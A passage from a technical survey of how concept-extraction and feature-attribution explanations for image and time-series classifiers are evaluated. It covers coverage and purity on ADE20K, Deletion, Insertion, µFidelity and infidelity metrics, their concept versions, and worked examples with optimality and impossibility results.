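Out of the usual 150 ADE20K classes, these coverages correspond to about 4 classes for k-means, 12 each for PCA and semi-NMF, 40 for the ordinary autoencoder and 61 for the nested autoencoder.

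Beattie and colleagues conclude that autoencoders find more known concepts even though they offer no better balance between reconstruction and sparsity. The ordinary autoencoder is weak evidence for this because it also has a much lower error than PCA, while using about 50% more active concepts. The nested version is better evidence because it has the best coverage in the table, recovering the most classes, but the worst reconstruction error. Anyone choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error would therefore have rejected it.

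Dictionary size also affects coverage, because the score takes the best concept for each class. The autoencoders had 16,384 concepts to choose from, while the PCA result appears to come from 256. But size can't be the whole explanation, since k-means also had 16,384 concepts and covered the fewest classes.

Beattie and colleagues also ranked autoencoder concepts by how well they separated pairs of butterfly subspecies that mimic each other. For each concept, they estimated the probability q that its maximum coefficient is higher in a random image of one subspecies than in a random image of the other, and scored the concept as 2|q − 0.5|. High-ranking concepts consistently matched traits that biologists already use to tell the subspecies apart. The ranking still requires subspecies labels, but not trait labels.

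### When one object becomes several concepts

K-means has the second-highest purity on ADE20K but almost no coverage, which suggests that it splits each class across many clusters. It has 16,384 clusters for 150 classes, or about 109 per class. A cluster that contains only sky, but just 1% of all the sky patches, has perfect purity and an average precision close to zero.

Similarly, any concept that marks a fraction r of a class's patches and nothing else has an average precision of about r when the class is rare, because the class's remaining patches are scattered through the rest of the ranking. If three concepts divide "grass" equally, each scores about 0.33 and the class counts as covered. With four, each scores about 0.25 and the class counts as missed, even though together they mark every patch of grass.

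Autoencoders also split objects, as in the "grass" map with holes that Mencattini and colleagues found. Matryoshka (nested) autoencoders are designed to reduce this splitting. During training they must reconstruct the activations from the first few concepts alone, then from progressively longer initial parts of the dictionary, so the early concepts have to be general. On ADE20K, coverage rose from 0.264 to 0.405 with nesting, but the number of active concepts per patch also fell from 379 to 6.5, so the experiment does not separate the effect of nesting from that of greater sparsity.

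Splitting a class into several concepts is sometimes correct. A network may distinguish long grass from a mown lawn, and two concepts for "grass" would then describe it better than one. ADE20K's classes reflect what its annotators chose to mark. A more tolerant test would let a small group of concepts jointly represent a class and report the group's size, though larger groups would make chance matches more likely.

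### A ranking that reversed, on time series

One of the clearest conflicts between the two kinds of correctness comes from outside image classification. In *CENDRe*, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) studied networks that classify time series, sequences of measurements such as vibration readings. They added squares, triangles and semicircles to noisy waves, then compared their new method with a time-series version of ECLAD and an older method called MultiVISION.

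They replaced the two ECLAD scores with versions that need no threshold. Let A(p, k) be the average share of concept k's mask that lies inside planted feature p. For a single series of measurements, the new representation score is the average over features of the best A(p, k), and the new importance score is

Σₖ Iₖ maxₚ A(p, k) / Σₖ Iₖ.

| Method (time series, not images) | Representation | Importance |
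|---|---|---|
| ECLAD for time series | 0.741 | 0.556 |
| CENDRe, k-means version | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| CENDRe, default version | 0.651 | 0.792 |
| CENDRe, density-based version | 0.633 | 0.858 |
| MultiVISION | 0.525 | 0.722 |

The first four methods rank in exactly the opposite order on importance as on representation. Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that the networks use only part of a shape. ECLAD marks a whole square, while CENDRe puts most weight on the corners, where the signal differs most from the background. This may be true, but it doesn't explain CENDRe's lower representation score, because a mask confined to the corners lies inside the square and would get a perfect score. Their other explanation is more convincing. They tried several numbers of concepts for ECLAD, MultiVISION and the k-means version of CENDRe, and reported the one with the best representation score. The other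 two versions of CENDRe chose the number automatically.

The importance scores should also be compared with a chance level. Holzapfel and colleagues point out that a network can learn "no square" as easily as "square", so they count the absence of each shape as a planted feature, covering everything outside that shape. A shape lasts only 40 of the 400 time steps, so a featureless mask spread evenly over the series would have at least 90% of its weight in an "absence" region and, by the published formula, an importance score of at least 0.9. None of the tested methods reached an average of 0.9. MultiVISION's masks showed no coherent pattern, yet it scored well above ECLAD. The reversal therefore shows that the two scores can disagree sharply, but it is poor evidence that CENDRe's importances are more accurate.

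### Does a missing concept mean that the method failed?

All these tests start from what is in the images, but an explanation should describe the network. Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure assumes the network has learned the intended features, which nobody can guarantee. If the assumption fails, a method that leaves out a planted feature may be right. In the AB example, A could be missing because the extraction method overlooked it, because the network encodes it without using it, or because the network never learned it.

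The same doubt applies to concepts that merge several planted features. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) argues that no single predefined set is enough to judge discovered concepts, because different sets can represent the images equally well. On images of synthetic shapes, a single concept from its method often covered several shapes, which lowered the purity score. But if two shapes always have the same effect on the label, a network doesn't need to distinguish them, so a merged concept may be accurate.

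Researchers can separate some of these cases by testing whether the network encodes the feature. They train a linear classifier on the activations with the feature's labels, as TCAV does. If the classifier detects the feature reliably but the extraction method has no matching concept, the method has missed a feature the network encodes. Tests on DINOv3 can go no further than this, because the network was trained without classes and the ADE20K experiment involved no predictions to explain.

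Researchers can test whether a classifier uses a feature by redrawing the image without it and checking whether the output changes. They can then judge the feature's importance by the observed change rather than by the designer's intention. AB is badly suited to this test because an image with no letter is unlike anything the network saw in training. The older shapes of Yeh and colleagues are better suited because they appear independently, so removing one leaves an image that could have been in the training set. Each of the five relevant shapes also affects at least one label in a way that the other shapes cannot reproduce. A network that gets all the labels right must therefore respond to all five, and a method that aims to explain its predictions should identify them all.

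## How is an importance score tested by removing what it marks?

Researchers can redraw a computer-generated image without one of its shapes, but they can rarely do this with a photograph. Removal tests are an easier substitute, since researchers only have to cover pixels or switch off concepts and then run the model again. These tests also don't require a person to judge what matters in the image.

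### Six tests for pixels and regions

In the formulas below, f(x) is the score of the class in question, usually its probability, and φᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. Tⱼ is the set of the j pixels with the highest attributions, and N is the number of pixels. "Without" a set means that the pixels in the set take a replacement value, and "with only" a set means that all other pixels do.

| Test | Formula | Better when |
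|---|---|---|
| Deletion | (1/N) Σⱼ f(x without Tⱼ) | lower |
| Insertion | (1/N) Σⱼ f(x with only Tⱼ) | higher |
| Comprehensiveness | f(x) − f(x without R) | higher |
| Sufficiency | f(x) − f(x with only R) | lower |
| µFidelity | correlation of Σᵢ φᵢ (i in S) with f(x) − f(x without S), over random sets S of one size | higher |
| Infidelity | mean of [Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]², over random changes I | lower |

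*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the Deletion and Insertion metrics along with the RISE attribution method. Deletion starts with the whole image and removes pixels in order of importance, most important first. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred canvas and restores pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of the classifier's output as pixels are removed or restored, and it lies between 0 and 1 when that output is a probability. If a map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly under Deletion and rise quickly under Insertion.

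Some studies compute the score from only part of the curve, stopping after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, as *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes. A Deletion score that stops at 3.6% averages only over nearly whole images, so it will usually be much higher than a full-curve score for the same map. The replacement value also affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant grey and started Insertion from a blurred copy of the image.

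*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out that both scores depend mostly on the first steps. Once the probability is close to zero, the order of the remaining pixels hardly matters. Probabilities also distort the size of changes in the logit. In a two-class model, a fall in the logit from 7 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.999 to 0.982, but an equal fall from 2 to −1 lowers it from 0.88 to 0.27.

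Deletion and Insertion tend to favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid on which its own method computes attributions, using 1,000 ImageNet images and the MobileNetV2 classifier. Finer grids, which give sharper maps, improved Deletion, and coarser grids improved Insertion. With a sharp map, Deletion quickly removes the few pixels the prediction needs. Insertion starts from an empty canvas, where those few pixels may be unrecognisable by themselves, so a map that also marks their surroundings scores better.

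Both papers prefer Deletion because its influential first steps stay close to the original image, whereas Insertion starts far from it. The argument is reasonable, though *Making Sense of Dependence* reports that its own method leads on Deletion while RISE does well on Insertion. Testing whether a region is enough for the prediction still requires Insertion.

The Insertion results in *Look at the Variance!* show why a random map is a useful control. On 2,000 ImageNet images and four networks, RISE scored between 0.44 and 0.55, the Sobol method between 0.31 and 0.37, and a random map between 0.12 and 0.23. Occlusion scored below the random map on three of the four networks. RISE may have an advantage because it computes its maps from the model's outputs on partly masked images, similar to those in the test.

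### Tests of a single region

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency evaluate one selected set R, such as the ten highest-scoring regions. DeYoung and colleagues defined both for text, where R is a set of words. If R is the set Tⱼ, comprehensiveness is the original score minus one point of the Deletion curve, and sufficiency is the original score minus one point of the Insertion curve. AOPC averages the drop in score over many points of the Deletion curve. When it uses the same points and replacement values as Deletion, it equals the original score minus the Deletion score, so both measures rank the maps of one image in the same order.

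A region can do well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency, or the reverse. The earlier model with two redundant inputs, G(u) = min(1, u₁ + u₂) + 0.2u₃, is an example. All three inputs equal 1, so the output is 1.2. The comprehensiveness of a single input is the same as its Occlusion score, which is 0 for input 1 and 0.2 for input 3, so input 3 is the better explanation by this measure. Input 1 alone gives an output of 1.0 and input 3 alone gives 0.2, so their sufficiencies are 0.2 and 1.0. Lower sufficiency is better, so input 1 is the better explanation by that measure.

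Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. They argue that the measures test different claims. A marked region can mean that the prediction depends on it or that it is enough to support the prediction, and a heatmap does not specify which. On this view, estimating either measure better would not settle the disagreement, and the user has to decide which claim the explanation should make.

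### Tests of the scores themselves

Deletion and Insertion use only the order of the attributions. If one pixel has a score of 10, the result is the same whether the next-ranked pixel has a score of 9 or 0.1. µFidelity and infidelity also use the values.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defined the score that later work calls µFidelity. The metric draws many random sets of pixels of the same size. For each set, it adds up the attributions and measures how far the output drops when those pixels are set to a replacement value. The score is the correlation between these sums and the drops in output, so its maximum is 1. Bhatt and colleagues caution that the estimate may be inaccurate, because a sample covers only a small part of all possible sets.

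If the sets varied in size, larger ones would tend to have both larger attribution sums and larger falls in the output, so even a map with the same positive score everywhere would appear to predict the output. With a fixed size, µFidelity stays the same if all the attributions are doubled or 5 is added to each, because it is a correlation. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an attribution of 2 corresponds to a fall of 2 in the output.

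Infidelity does test the amounts. The user chooses a distribution of random changes I to the image, and the score is the mean squared error of the map's predictions of how the output responds. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the attribution that minimises it:

φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))].

This is a least-squares regression of the changes in output on the changes in the pixels. If every I removes a single pixel, φ* is each pixel's Occlusion score divided by how much that pixel changed. If I is small random noise, φ* is close to the gradient. The choice of I therefore largely determines which kind of method scores best.

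### The same tests on concepts

Fel and colleagues adapted three of the tests to concepts in 2023. The adapted tests change an image's k coefficients u and record the output G(u) = g(uVᵀ). They remove a concept by setting its coefficient to zero, as in Occlusion. Zero is a more natural replacement value for concepts than for pixels, since a zero coefficient means the concept is absent.

C-Deletion removes the concepts one at a time, from the most important downwards. With Dⱼ for the output after j removals, the score is the area under the curve:

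(1/k) Σⱼ (Dⱼ + Dⱼ₊₁)/2, for j from 0 to k − 1.

A lower C-Deletion score is better. C-Insertion starts with all the coefficients at zero and restores them one at a time, and a larger area under the output curve is better. C-µFidelity is the correlation, across random sets of concepts, between a set's importance and the fall in output when its coefficients are set to zero. A higher correlation is better.

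To illustrate the tests, suppose a dictionary has three concepts, "dirt", "blade" and "fur", and a photograph has coefficients u = (4, 1, 1.5) for them. Let g be linear with no constant term, with weights (1, 2, −2) for the class "shovel". The photograph contains a lot of dirt, which is weak evidence for a shovel, a little blade, which is stronger evidence, and some fur, which is evidence against. Multiplying each coefficient by its weight gives contributions of 4, 2 and −3, which add up to a logit of 3.

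Gradient times Input equals these contributions, so it ranks dirt first, blade second and fur third. The plain gradient equals the weights, (1, 2, −2), and ranks blade first, dirt second and fur third.

For Sobol indices, multiply each contribution cᵢ by an independent random number between 0 and 1. The variance that concept i adds to the logit is cᵢ²/12. With a linear g there are no interactions, so each index is that concept's share of the total variance:

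cᵢ² / Σⱼ cⱼ² = 16/29, 4/29 and 9/29.

The order is dirt, fur, blade.

When C-Deletion follows the order from Gradient times Input, the logit starts at 3. Removing dirt lowers it by 4 to −1, removing blade lowers it to −3, and removing fur raises it to 0. The average heights of the three segments are 1, −2 and −1.5, so the area is −2.5/3 = −0.83. The same calculation gives the area for the other curves.

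| Importance score | Order | Deletion curve | C-Deletion | Insertion curve | C-Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times Input | dirt, blade, fur | 3, −1, −3, 0 | −0.83 | 0, 4, 6, 3 | 3.83 |
| Gradient | blade, dirt, fur | 3, 1, −3, 0 | −0.17 | 0, 2, 6, 3 | 3.17 |
| Sobol | dirt, fur, blade | 3, −1, 2, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 4, 1, 3 | 2.17 |
| Average of all orders | | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.50 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.50 |

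Gradient times Input scores best on both tests because it multiplies each concept's weight by the amount of that concept in the image. When g is linear, removing the concept lowers the logit by exactly this product. No other ordering of the concepts can do better here, and Fel and colleagues prove a general version of this for the penultimate layer.

The gradient does worse because it doesn't account for the amount of each concept. Blade has twice the weight of dirt but a quarter of the coefficient, so removing blade first lowers the logit by only 2, while removing dirt first would lower it by 4. Sobol indices account for the amount but not the sign. They rank fur second because it changes the logit more than blade does, but removing fur raises the logit. All three scores still do better than the average order.

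Sobol therefore comes last because its score doesn't match what the tests measure. Fur has more effect on this prediction than blade, and an auditor may well want to know that, but C-Deletion and C-Insertion favor only scores that rank evidence for the class first and evidence against it last. Adding a sign does not always help with real networks. On the pixel version of Insertion, *Look at the Variance!* reports lower scores for a signed Sobol method than for the unsigned one on all four networks.

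C-Insertion adds no information about the order in this example. When g is linear, its output after some concepts are deleted and its output from those concepts alone add up to a constant, which is 3 here. Each pair of areas in the table also adds up to 3, so the two tests must rank the importance scores identically. They can disagree only when g is nonlinear, as in the example with redundant inputs.

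C-µFidelity gives the same ranking, with scores of 1 for Gradient times Input, 0.87 for the gradient and 0.37 for Sobol, whether the sets contain one concept or two. Infidelity depends on the units of I. If I is a change in the coefficients, the gradient predicts every change in the logit exactly and has an infidelity of 0. Gradient times Input has a high infidelity because it already includes the coefficients and the formula multiplies by them again. For example, removing dirt lowers the logit by 4, but the formula predicts a drop of 4 × 4 = 16. If I instead marks each concept as switched off (1) or unchanged (0), Gradient times Input has an infidelity of 0 and the gradient does not.

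### In which order does C-Insertion add concepts?

The main text of the 2023 paper describes C-Insertion as adding concepts in increasing order of importance, so the least important concept would go first. But the proof in the paper's appendix adds the most important concept first, as Petsiuk and colleagues did with pixels.

The two versions give very different scores. In the example, adding concepts in increasing order of Gradient times Input means adding fur, then blade, then dirt, which gives the curve 0, −3, −1, 3. This is the deletion curve backwards. The same happens for any g, linear or not, because the concepts left after deleting the most important ones are exactly those that increasing order adds first. With increasing order, C-Insertion would therefore always equal C-Deletion, yet the paper counts a high score as good on one and a low score as good on the other. The order in the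 proof must be the intended one, and anyone who implements the test from the main text alone would give the best scores to the worst rankings.

### Importance scores across the layers of ResNet50

Fel and colleagues used NMF to find concepts in the outputs of four successive blocks of ResNet50, then applied eight importance scores to those concepts and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. On all three tests, the average over the eight scores was better for the later blocks. They conclude that importance estimates become more faithful towards the end of the network, and they then use the penultimate layer with Integrated Gradients.

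The tests' agreement is useful because each has a different weakness when comparing layers. The two areas depend on the size of the output that g computes from the rebuilt activations, and the dictionaries generally reconstructed the earlier blocks less well. C-µFidelity is a correlation, so the overall size of the output doesn't affect it.

But the trend depends at least as much on g as on the importance scores. After an early block, g still contains many nonlinear layers, and the effect of removing one concept depends on which others remain. After the last block, g is little more than a linear map, so a single number per concept can describe its effect almost completely. If the network were cut at the logits, the class score would be the only "concept" that mattered, and any sensible method would rank it first. High test scores near the output are therefore a good reason to trust the importance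 numbers there, but only weak evidence that the last layer offers the most informative concepts.

The comparison also doesn't separate Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE at the layer that Fel and colleagues recommend, because all four are optimal there. Choosing between them requires another criterion, such as computing time.

### C-Deletion with image segments

In 2025, Grobrügge and colleagues evaluated HU-MCD, their version of multi-dimensional concept discovery, with tests called C-Deletion and C-Insertion. Despite their names, these tests remove parts of the image instead of setting coefficients to zero. They plot the classifier's accuracy, instead of a logit, against the share of pixels covered.

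HU-MCD uses the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts, to divide a photograph into segments. It then assigns each segment to the concept most active in it. A concept's importance for that photograph is the average contribution of its segments to the class score. The test masks all the segments of one concept at a time, starting with the most important concept. C-Insertion begins with everything masked and reveals the concepts in the same order.

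Grobrügge and colleagues used both tests to compare HU-MCD with ACE, the original MCD and a random control, using a ResNet50 and 500 ImageNet validation images, 50 from each of ten classes. HU-MCD did best overall on both tests. Its lead over MCD was smaller on C-Insertion, where its accuracy was either higher than MCD's or about the same, and ACE was close to the random control.

The HU-MCD paper takes this faster drop in accuracy as evidence that its importance scores are faithful. However, the methods differ in the regions they remove as well as the order in which they remove them. HU-MCD's segments follow the edges of objects, while MCD's regions come from a coarse grid. A segment that fits a zebra exactly removes the whole animal while covering as few pixels as possible, so accuracy per covered pixel falls faster even if both methods rank the zebra first. ACE is at a further disadvantage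 because its TCAV scores apply to a whole class and cannot adapt to the individual photograph. A cleaner test of the importance scores would use HU-MCD's segments for every method and change only the order of removal.

The test also covers only common concepts. To keep the averages meaningful, Grobrügge and colleagues masked only those that occur in at least 75% of the images. A rare concept, such as the human hand that HU-MCD found in some photographs of tailed frogs, could be decisive for a few predictions without affecting the curves.

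### What the dictionary fails to rebuild

The coefficient tests of Fel and colleagues have a larger gap because they run g only on rebuilt activations, which omit the part the dictionary leaves out, r = a − uVᵀ. If g is linear with class weights w, the classifier's real logit f(x) is G(u) + r·w, and none of the three tests includes r·w.

Suppose the invented photograph also shows a wooden handle, which the dictionary has no concept for and which adds 5 to the logit. The classifier's logit is then 8, but G(u) is still 3, and every number in the table stays the same. Gradient times Input still has a perfect C-µFidelity of 1, although the explanation omits the strongest evidence in the image. If the test instead started from the real activations and subtracted the concepts one by one, the curve would be 8, 4, 2, 5, so more than half of the logit would remain after all the concepts were removed.

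C-Deletion can even improve when a dictionary is missing a concept. If dirt is left out of the example and the coefficients of blade and fur stay the same, the contributions are 2 and −3 and the deletion curve is −1, −3, 0. The area falls from −0.83 to −1.75, which counts as an improvement. C-Insertion falls from 3.83 to 0.75, which correctly counts as a worse result. C-Deletion can therefore compare several importance scores on one dictionary, but it is a poor way to compare dictionaries.

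The gap may be large, since NMF's reconstruction error on ResNet50 was large in the 2023 comparison, but the missing share of the logit can't be calculated from that error alone. Reporting f(x) next to G(u) for the same images would show the gap. One can also add r back at every step and compute g(uVᵀ + r), so that the curve starts at the classifier's real output. With a linear g, this shifts every point on the curve by the same amount and cannot change which removal order scores best. At earlier layers it can, because the effect of removing a concept may depend on what else the activations contain. Another option is to rank r alongside the concepts. If r matters more than any concept, the dictionary is missing the main reason for the prediction.

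MCD and HU-MCD already calculate such a contribution for everything outside their concepts. The segment test also avoids rebuilt activations, since it runs the whole classifier on masked images. But Grobrügge and colleagues excluded segments that mainly match the space outside the concepts, because they assumed these carry little meaning. The test therefore never masks those segments as a separate concept and cannot measure how much the prediction depends on them.

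## What can be proved about importance scores?

In the three-concept example, Gradient times Input had the best possible results on C-Deletion, C-Insertion and C-µFidelity. In 2023, Fel and colleagues proved that this holds for any dictionary at the penultimate layer, and that three other importance scores do equally well there. Their proofs work because the logit is a linear function of that layer's activations. For nonlinear models, the main theorems show what importance scores cannot do.

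### The scores in closed form

At the penultimate layer, the logit computed from the rebuilt activations is

G(u) = b + c₁ + … + cₖ, with cᵢ = uᵢ(vᵢ·w),

where w holds the class's weights and b is a constant. The contribution cᵢ is the amount of concept i in the image multiplied by how strongly its vector points along the class weights. Most importance scores then reduce to a simple formula.

The gradient with respect to uᵢ is vᵢ·w, whatever the image. Gradient times Input multiplies it by uᵢ, which gives cᵢ. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient on the way from zero to u, but the gradient is the same at every point, so the result is again cᵢ. Occlusion subtracts the logit without concept i from the full logit, which leaves cᵢ. RISE keeps concept i whole and multiplies every other concept by a random number with a mean of ½, so its score is

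b + cᵢ + ½ Σⱼ₍ⱼ≠ᵢ₎ cⱼ = ½cᵢ + (b + ½ Σⱼ cⱼ).

The bracket is the same for every concept, so RISE is half the contribution plus a constant.

The paper's appendix gives the Integrated Gradients score as ½cᵢ because of a stray factor inside the integral. This must be a slip, since the scores have to add up to G(u) − G(0), the full sum of the contributions. Halving every score changes neither the ranking nor the correlation, so the theorems still hold.

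| Score | Value for concept i | Always best on C-Deletion and C-Insertion? | C-µFidelity always 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion | cᵢ | yes | yes |
| RISE | ½cᵢ + constant | yes | yes |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | vᵢ·w | no | no |
| VarGrad | 0 | no | undefined |
| Sobol (total) | cᵢ² / Σⱼ cⱼ² | only if no cᵢ is negative | no |

### Why one order is best at every step

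After n steps of C-Insertion, the logit is b plus the contributions of the n concepts restored so far. It is highest when these are the n concepts with the largest contributions. If a set left out a concept with a larger contribution than one it included, swapping the two would raise the logit. Adding the concept with the next largest contribution to the best set of n gives the best set of n + 1. Restoring concepts in decreasing order of contribution therefore gives the highest possible logit at every step, and so the largest area under the curve.

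For C-Deletion, the logit after n removals is lowest when the n concepts with the largest contributions have been removed, so the same order is best. Any score that ranks the concepts by contribution is therefore optimal on both tests, whatever its values.

Fel and colleagues express this argument in terms of matroids. These are families of sets for which a greedy procedure, always taking the best item still available, finds the best total. They use the uniform matroid, which contains every set of at most n concepts. Their printed proof has two inequalities reversed, but the argument is sound.

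The argument fails when concepts interact. The earlier logit G(u) = min(1, u₁ + u₂) + 0.2u₃, in which concepts 1 and 2 are redundant, is a counterexample when every coefficient uᵢ equals 1. The best single concept to delete is concept 3, which lowers the logit from 1.2 to 1.0. The best pair to delete is concepts 1 and 2, which lowers it to 0.2. An order that starts with concept 3 cannot have deleted exactly concepts 1 and 2 after two steps, so no order is best at every step.

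Deleting in the order 1, 2, 3 gives an area of 0.67 over the whole curve, and the order 3, 1, 2 gives 0.87. Integrated Gradients and RISE produce the first order, which is better, while Gradient times Input and Occlusion produce the second, although all four are optimal at the penultimate layer. The C-Insertion and C-Deletion tests also conflict on this model, so no importance score could get the best result on both. The order 1, 3, 2 has the best possible C-Insertion score (0.93) and the worst possible C-Deletion score (also 0.93).

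### C-µFidelity and the constant in RISE

C-µFidelity draws random sets S of m concepts. Deleting a set lowers the logit by the sum of its contributions. Suppose an importance score has the form φᵢ = αcᵢ + β, with α positive. Then

Σ φᵢ (i in S) = α Σ cᵢ (i in S) + mβ.

The summed scores therefore increase linearly with the drop in the logit, so their correlation with it is 1, provided that the drop varies between sets. This theorem has a stricter condition than the one for C-Deletion, because it depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their ranking. For example, cubing every contribution preserves the ranking, and hence the best C-Deletion score, but generally lowers the correlation.

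For RISE, the constant β is b + ½ Σⱼ cⱼ, and the sum includes it m times. This is harmless only because every set has the same size; if sizes varied, the constant would inflate the totals of the larger sets. In the three-concept example, the contributions are 4, 2 and −3, and RISE gives 3.5, 2.5 and 0. When sets of one and two concepts are pooled, its correlation falls to 0.91. If b were 10 instead of 0, the correlation would be 0.40, even though b does not depend on any concept. The correlations for the other three optimal scores would stay at 1.

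### Scores without the guarantee

SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the coefficients and averages the gradient over them. At the penultimate layer the gradient is constant, so SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient.

Because the gradient is constant, a concept's TCAV score at this layer can only be 0% or 100%. Fel and colleagues also summarise a class by counting how often each concept is the most important one in an image. With Integrated Gradients, the texture of the peel ranked first in 90% of the lemon samples. With gradient scores, the same concept would rank first in every image, even those that do not contain it.

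VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over the noisy copies instead of its average. At this layer the gradient is constant, so its variance is zero and every concept scores zero. This leaves no ranking to test, and any deletion curve depends on how the software breaks ties.

Sobol indices can be suboptimal on C-Deletion and C-Insertion only because they ignore signs. When no contribution is negative, they rank the concepts by contribution and are also optimal on both tests. Their C-µFidelity would still usually be a little below 1. For example, it is 0.99 for contributions of 4, 2 and 1 with sets of one concept. But NMF does not guarantee non-negative contributions, because it constrains the signs of the coefficients and concept vectors but not those of the class weights.

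### What the optimality theorems leave out

The theorems apply to logits, but many studies report probabilities. Suppose dirt adds 4 to the logit for "shovel" and 6 to the logit for "snowplough". Removing the dirt lowers the "shovel" logit but makes "shovel" more probable relative to "snowplough". So when there are many classes, ranking concepts by their contribution to one class's logit may not give the best order for that class's probability.

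The optimality results also assume that removing a concept means setting its coefficient to zero. If the test replaced the coefficient with its average ūᵢ instead, removing concept i would lower the logit by (uᵢ − ūᵢ)(vᵢ·w). Occlusion and Integrated Gradients would still be optimal if they also used the average as their baseline, but Gradient times Input would not.

Attribution methods can also miss evidence when a feature's value is zero. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a set of small tests for these methods, includes models in which a feature's zero value matters. Its example is a heart rate of zero, which is highly informative about a patient but may receive an attribution of zero.

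Each theorem concerns one image. If a single ranking is used for all images of a class, a concept's average contribution replaces its single-image contribution, because the average logit after any removal is b plus the sum of the remaining concepts' average contributions. Ranking concepts separately for each image does at least as well as using a single ranking.

Any measured difference between the four optimal scores at this layer must come from sampling error, ties or a programming mistake, so the theorem is useful for checking code. Gradient times Input is the obvious choice for saving computation, since RISE needs many random samples to approximate the same ranking.

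The proofs hold for any dictionary V, so Gradient times Input would have a C-µFidelity of 1 even if V consisted of random vectors. A perfect score shows that the importances are correct for G, but it isn't evidence that the concepts are meaningful or that the extraction method recovered the true ones.

### The choice of perturbation decides who wins on infidelity

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) introduced infidelity and derived the attribution that minimises it, for nonlinear models as well as linear ones. If f is linear with weights β, the earlier formula for this attribution reduces to β for any distribution of the random changes I that makes E[IIᵀ] invertible. The evaluator's choice among these distributions therefore does not affect which attribution is best.

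It does with a nonlinear model. The table shows the best attributions for the logit when concepts are redundant and all coefficients again equal 1.

| Perturbation | Best attribution for concepts 1, 2 and 3 | Corresponding method |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny change to one coefficient | 0, 0, 0.2 | Gradient |
| Removing one concept | 0, 0, 0.2 | Occlusion |
| Removing two concepts | 0.5, 0.5, −0.3 | none |
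| Removing sets drawn with Shapley weights | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | Shapley value |
| Removing all three concepts | any scores that add up to 1.2 | any complete attribution |

In the third row, concept 3 gets a negative score although it adds 0.2 to the logit. Removing concepts 1 and 3 together lowers the logit by only 0.2, because concept 2 compensates for the loss of concept 1. The scores of concepts 1 and 3, 0.5 and −0.3, also sum to 0.2, and the infidelity is exactly zero. A concept's score can therefore have a misleading sign even when the infidelity is perfect.

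Yeh and colleagues proved the general versions of these correspondences for the gradient, Occlusion, the Shapley value and complete attributions. They also designed a perturbation that removes random square patches, and gave the name Square to the attribution that minimises infidelity under it. On ImageNet, Square had an infidelity of 0.04, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the gradient-based methods. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Square's infidelity was 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to input features. But when they switched to SHAP's perturbations, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. They describe Square's lower infidelity under the square perturbation as expected, since Square optimises the metric directly.

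A perturbation chosen to fit a specific question can still be useful. Yeh and colleagues trained classifiers on images with a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the picture and another on the caption. Sixteen participants then tried to identify which half each classifier relied on. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity for removing a whole half, compared with 47% to 53% with the gradient-based methods. However, this perturbation had an advantage because it already divided the image into the two possible answers.

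The perturbations cannot come from the model itself. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the chosen distribution generates the comparisons without querying the model. The evaluator has to justify that distribution based on the question at hand. Sarpong and Commey argue more broadly that every attribution method depends on some choice of reference, path, perturbation or similar assumption.

Yeh and colleagues also studied max-sensitivity, the largest change in an attribution map when the image changes slightly. A map that never changes has a sensitivity of zero, the lowest possible value, for any model. They recommend reducing sensitivity only in ways that also reduce infidelity. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of MNIST digits lowered sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

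### When attributions are no better than guessing

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that popular methods can fail to beat random guessing on questions such as whether brightening a region would raise the class score. Their theorems cover attributions that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Attributions are complete if they add up to f(x) minus the average output over some baseline inputs, which is a different quantity from the completeness score for dictionaries. They are linear if adding two models adds their attributions. It follows that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give each feature its function's value at x minus that function's average over the baseline.

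For example, let t be the brightness of a region, with t = 0.5 in the image and t = 0 in the baseline. In model A, the region adds t to the class score. In model B, it adds 3t up to t = 0.25 and 1 − t beyond that. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the image, so the region's attribution is 0.5 in both models. If the models are otherwise identical, so are all their other attributions. But brightening the region slightly from t = 0.5 raises the score in A and lowers it in B.

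Models A and B have the same attributions, so any rule that uses only the attributions must treat them alike. If the rule returns "brightening raises the score" with probability q, it is right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

The argument needs two assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the small range of brightness that the question concerns, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave differently at the baseline and within that range. Bilodeau and colleagues call the second condition moderate and easily satisfied by neural networks, but it excludes linear models. If the region added βt to a linear model's score, the region's attribution would be 0.5β, which reveals the slope β.

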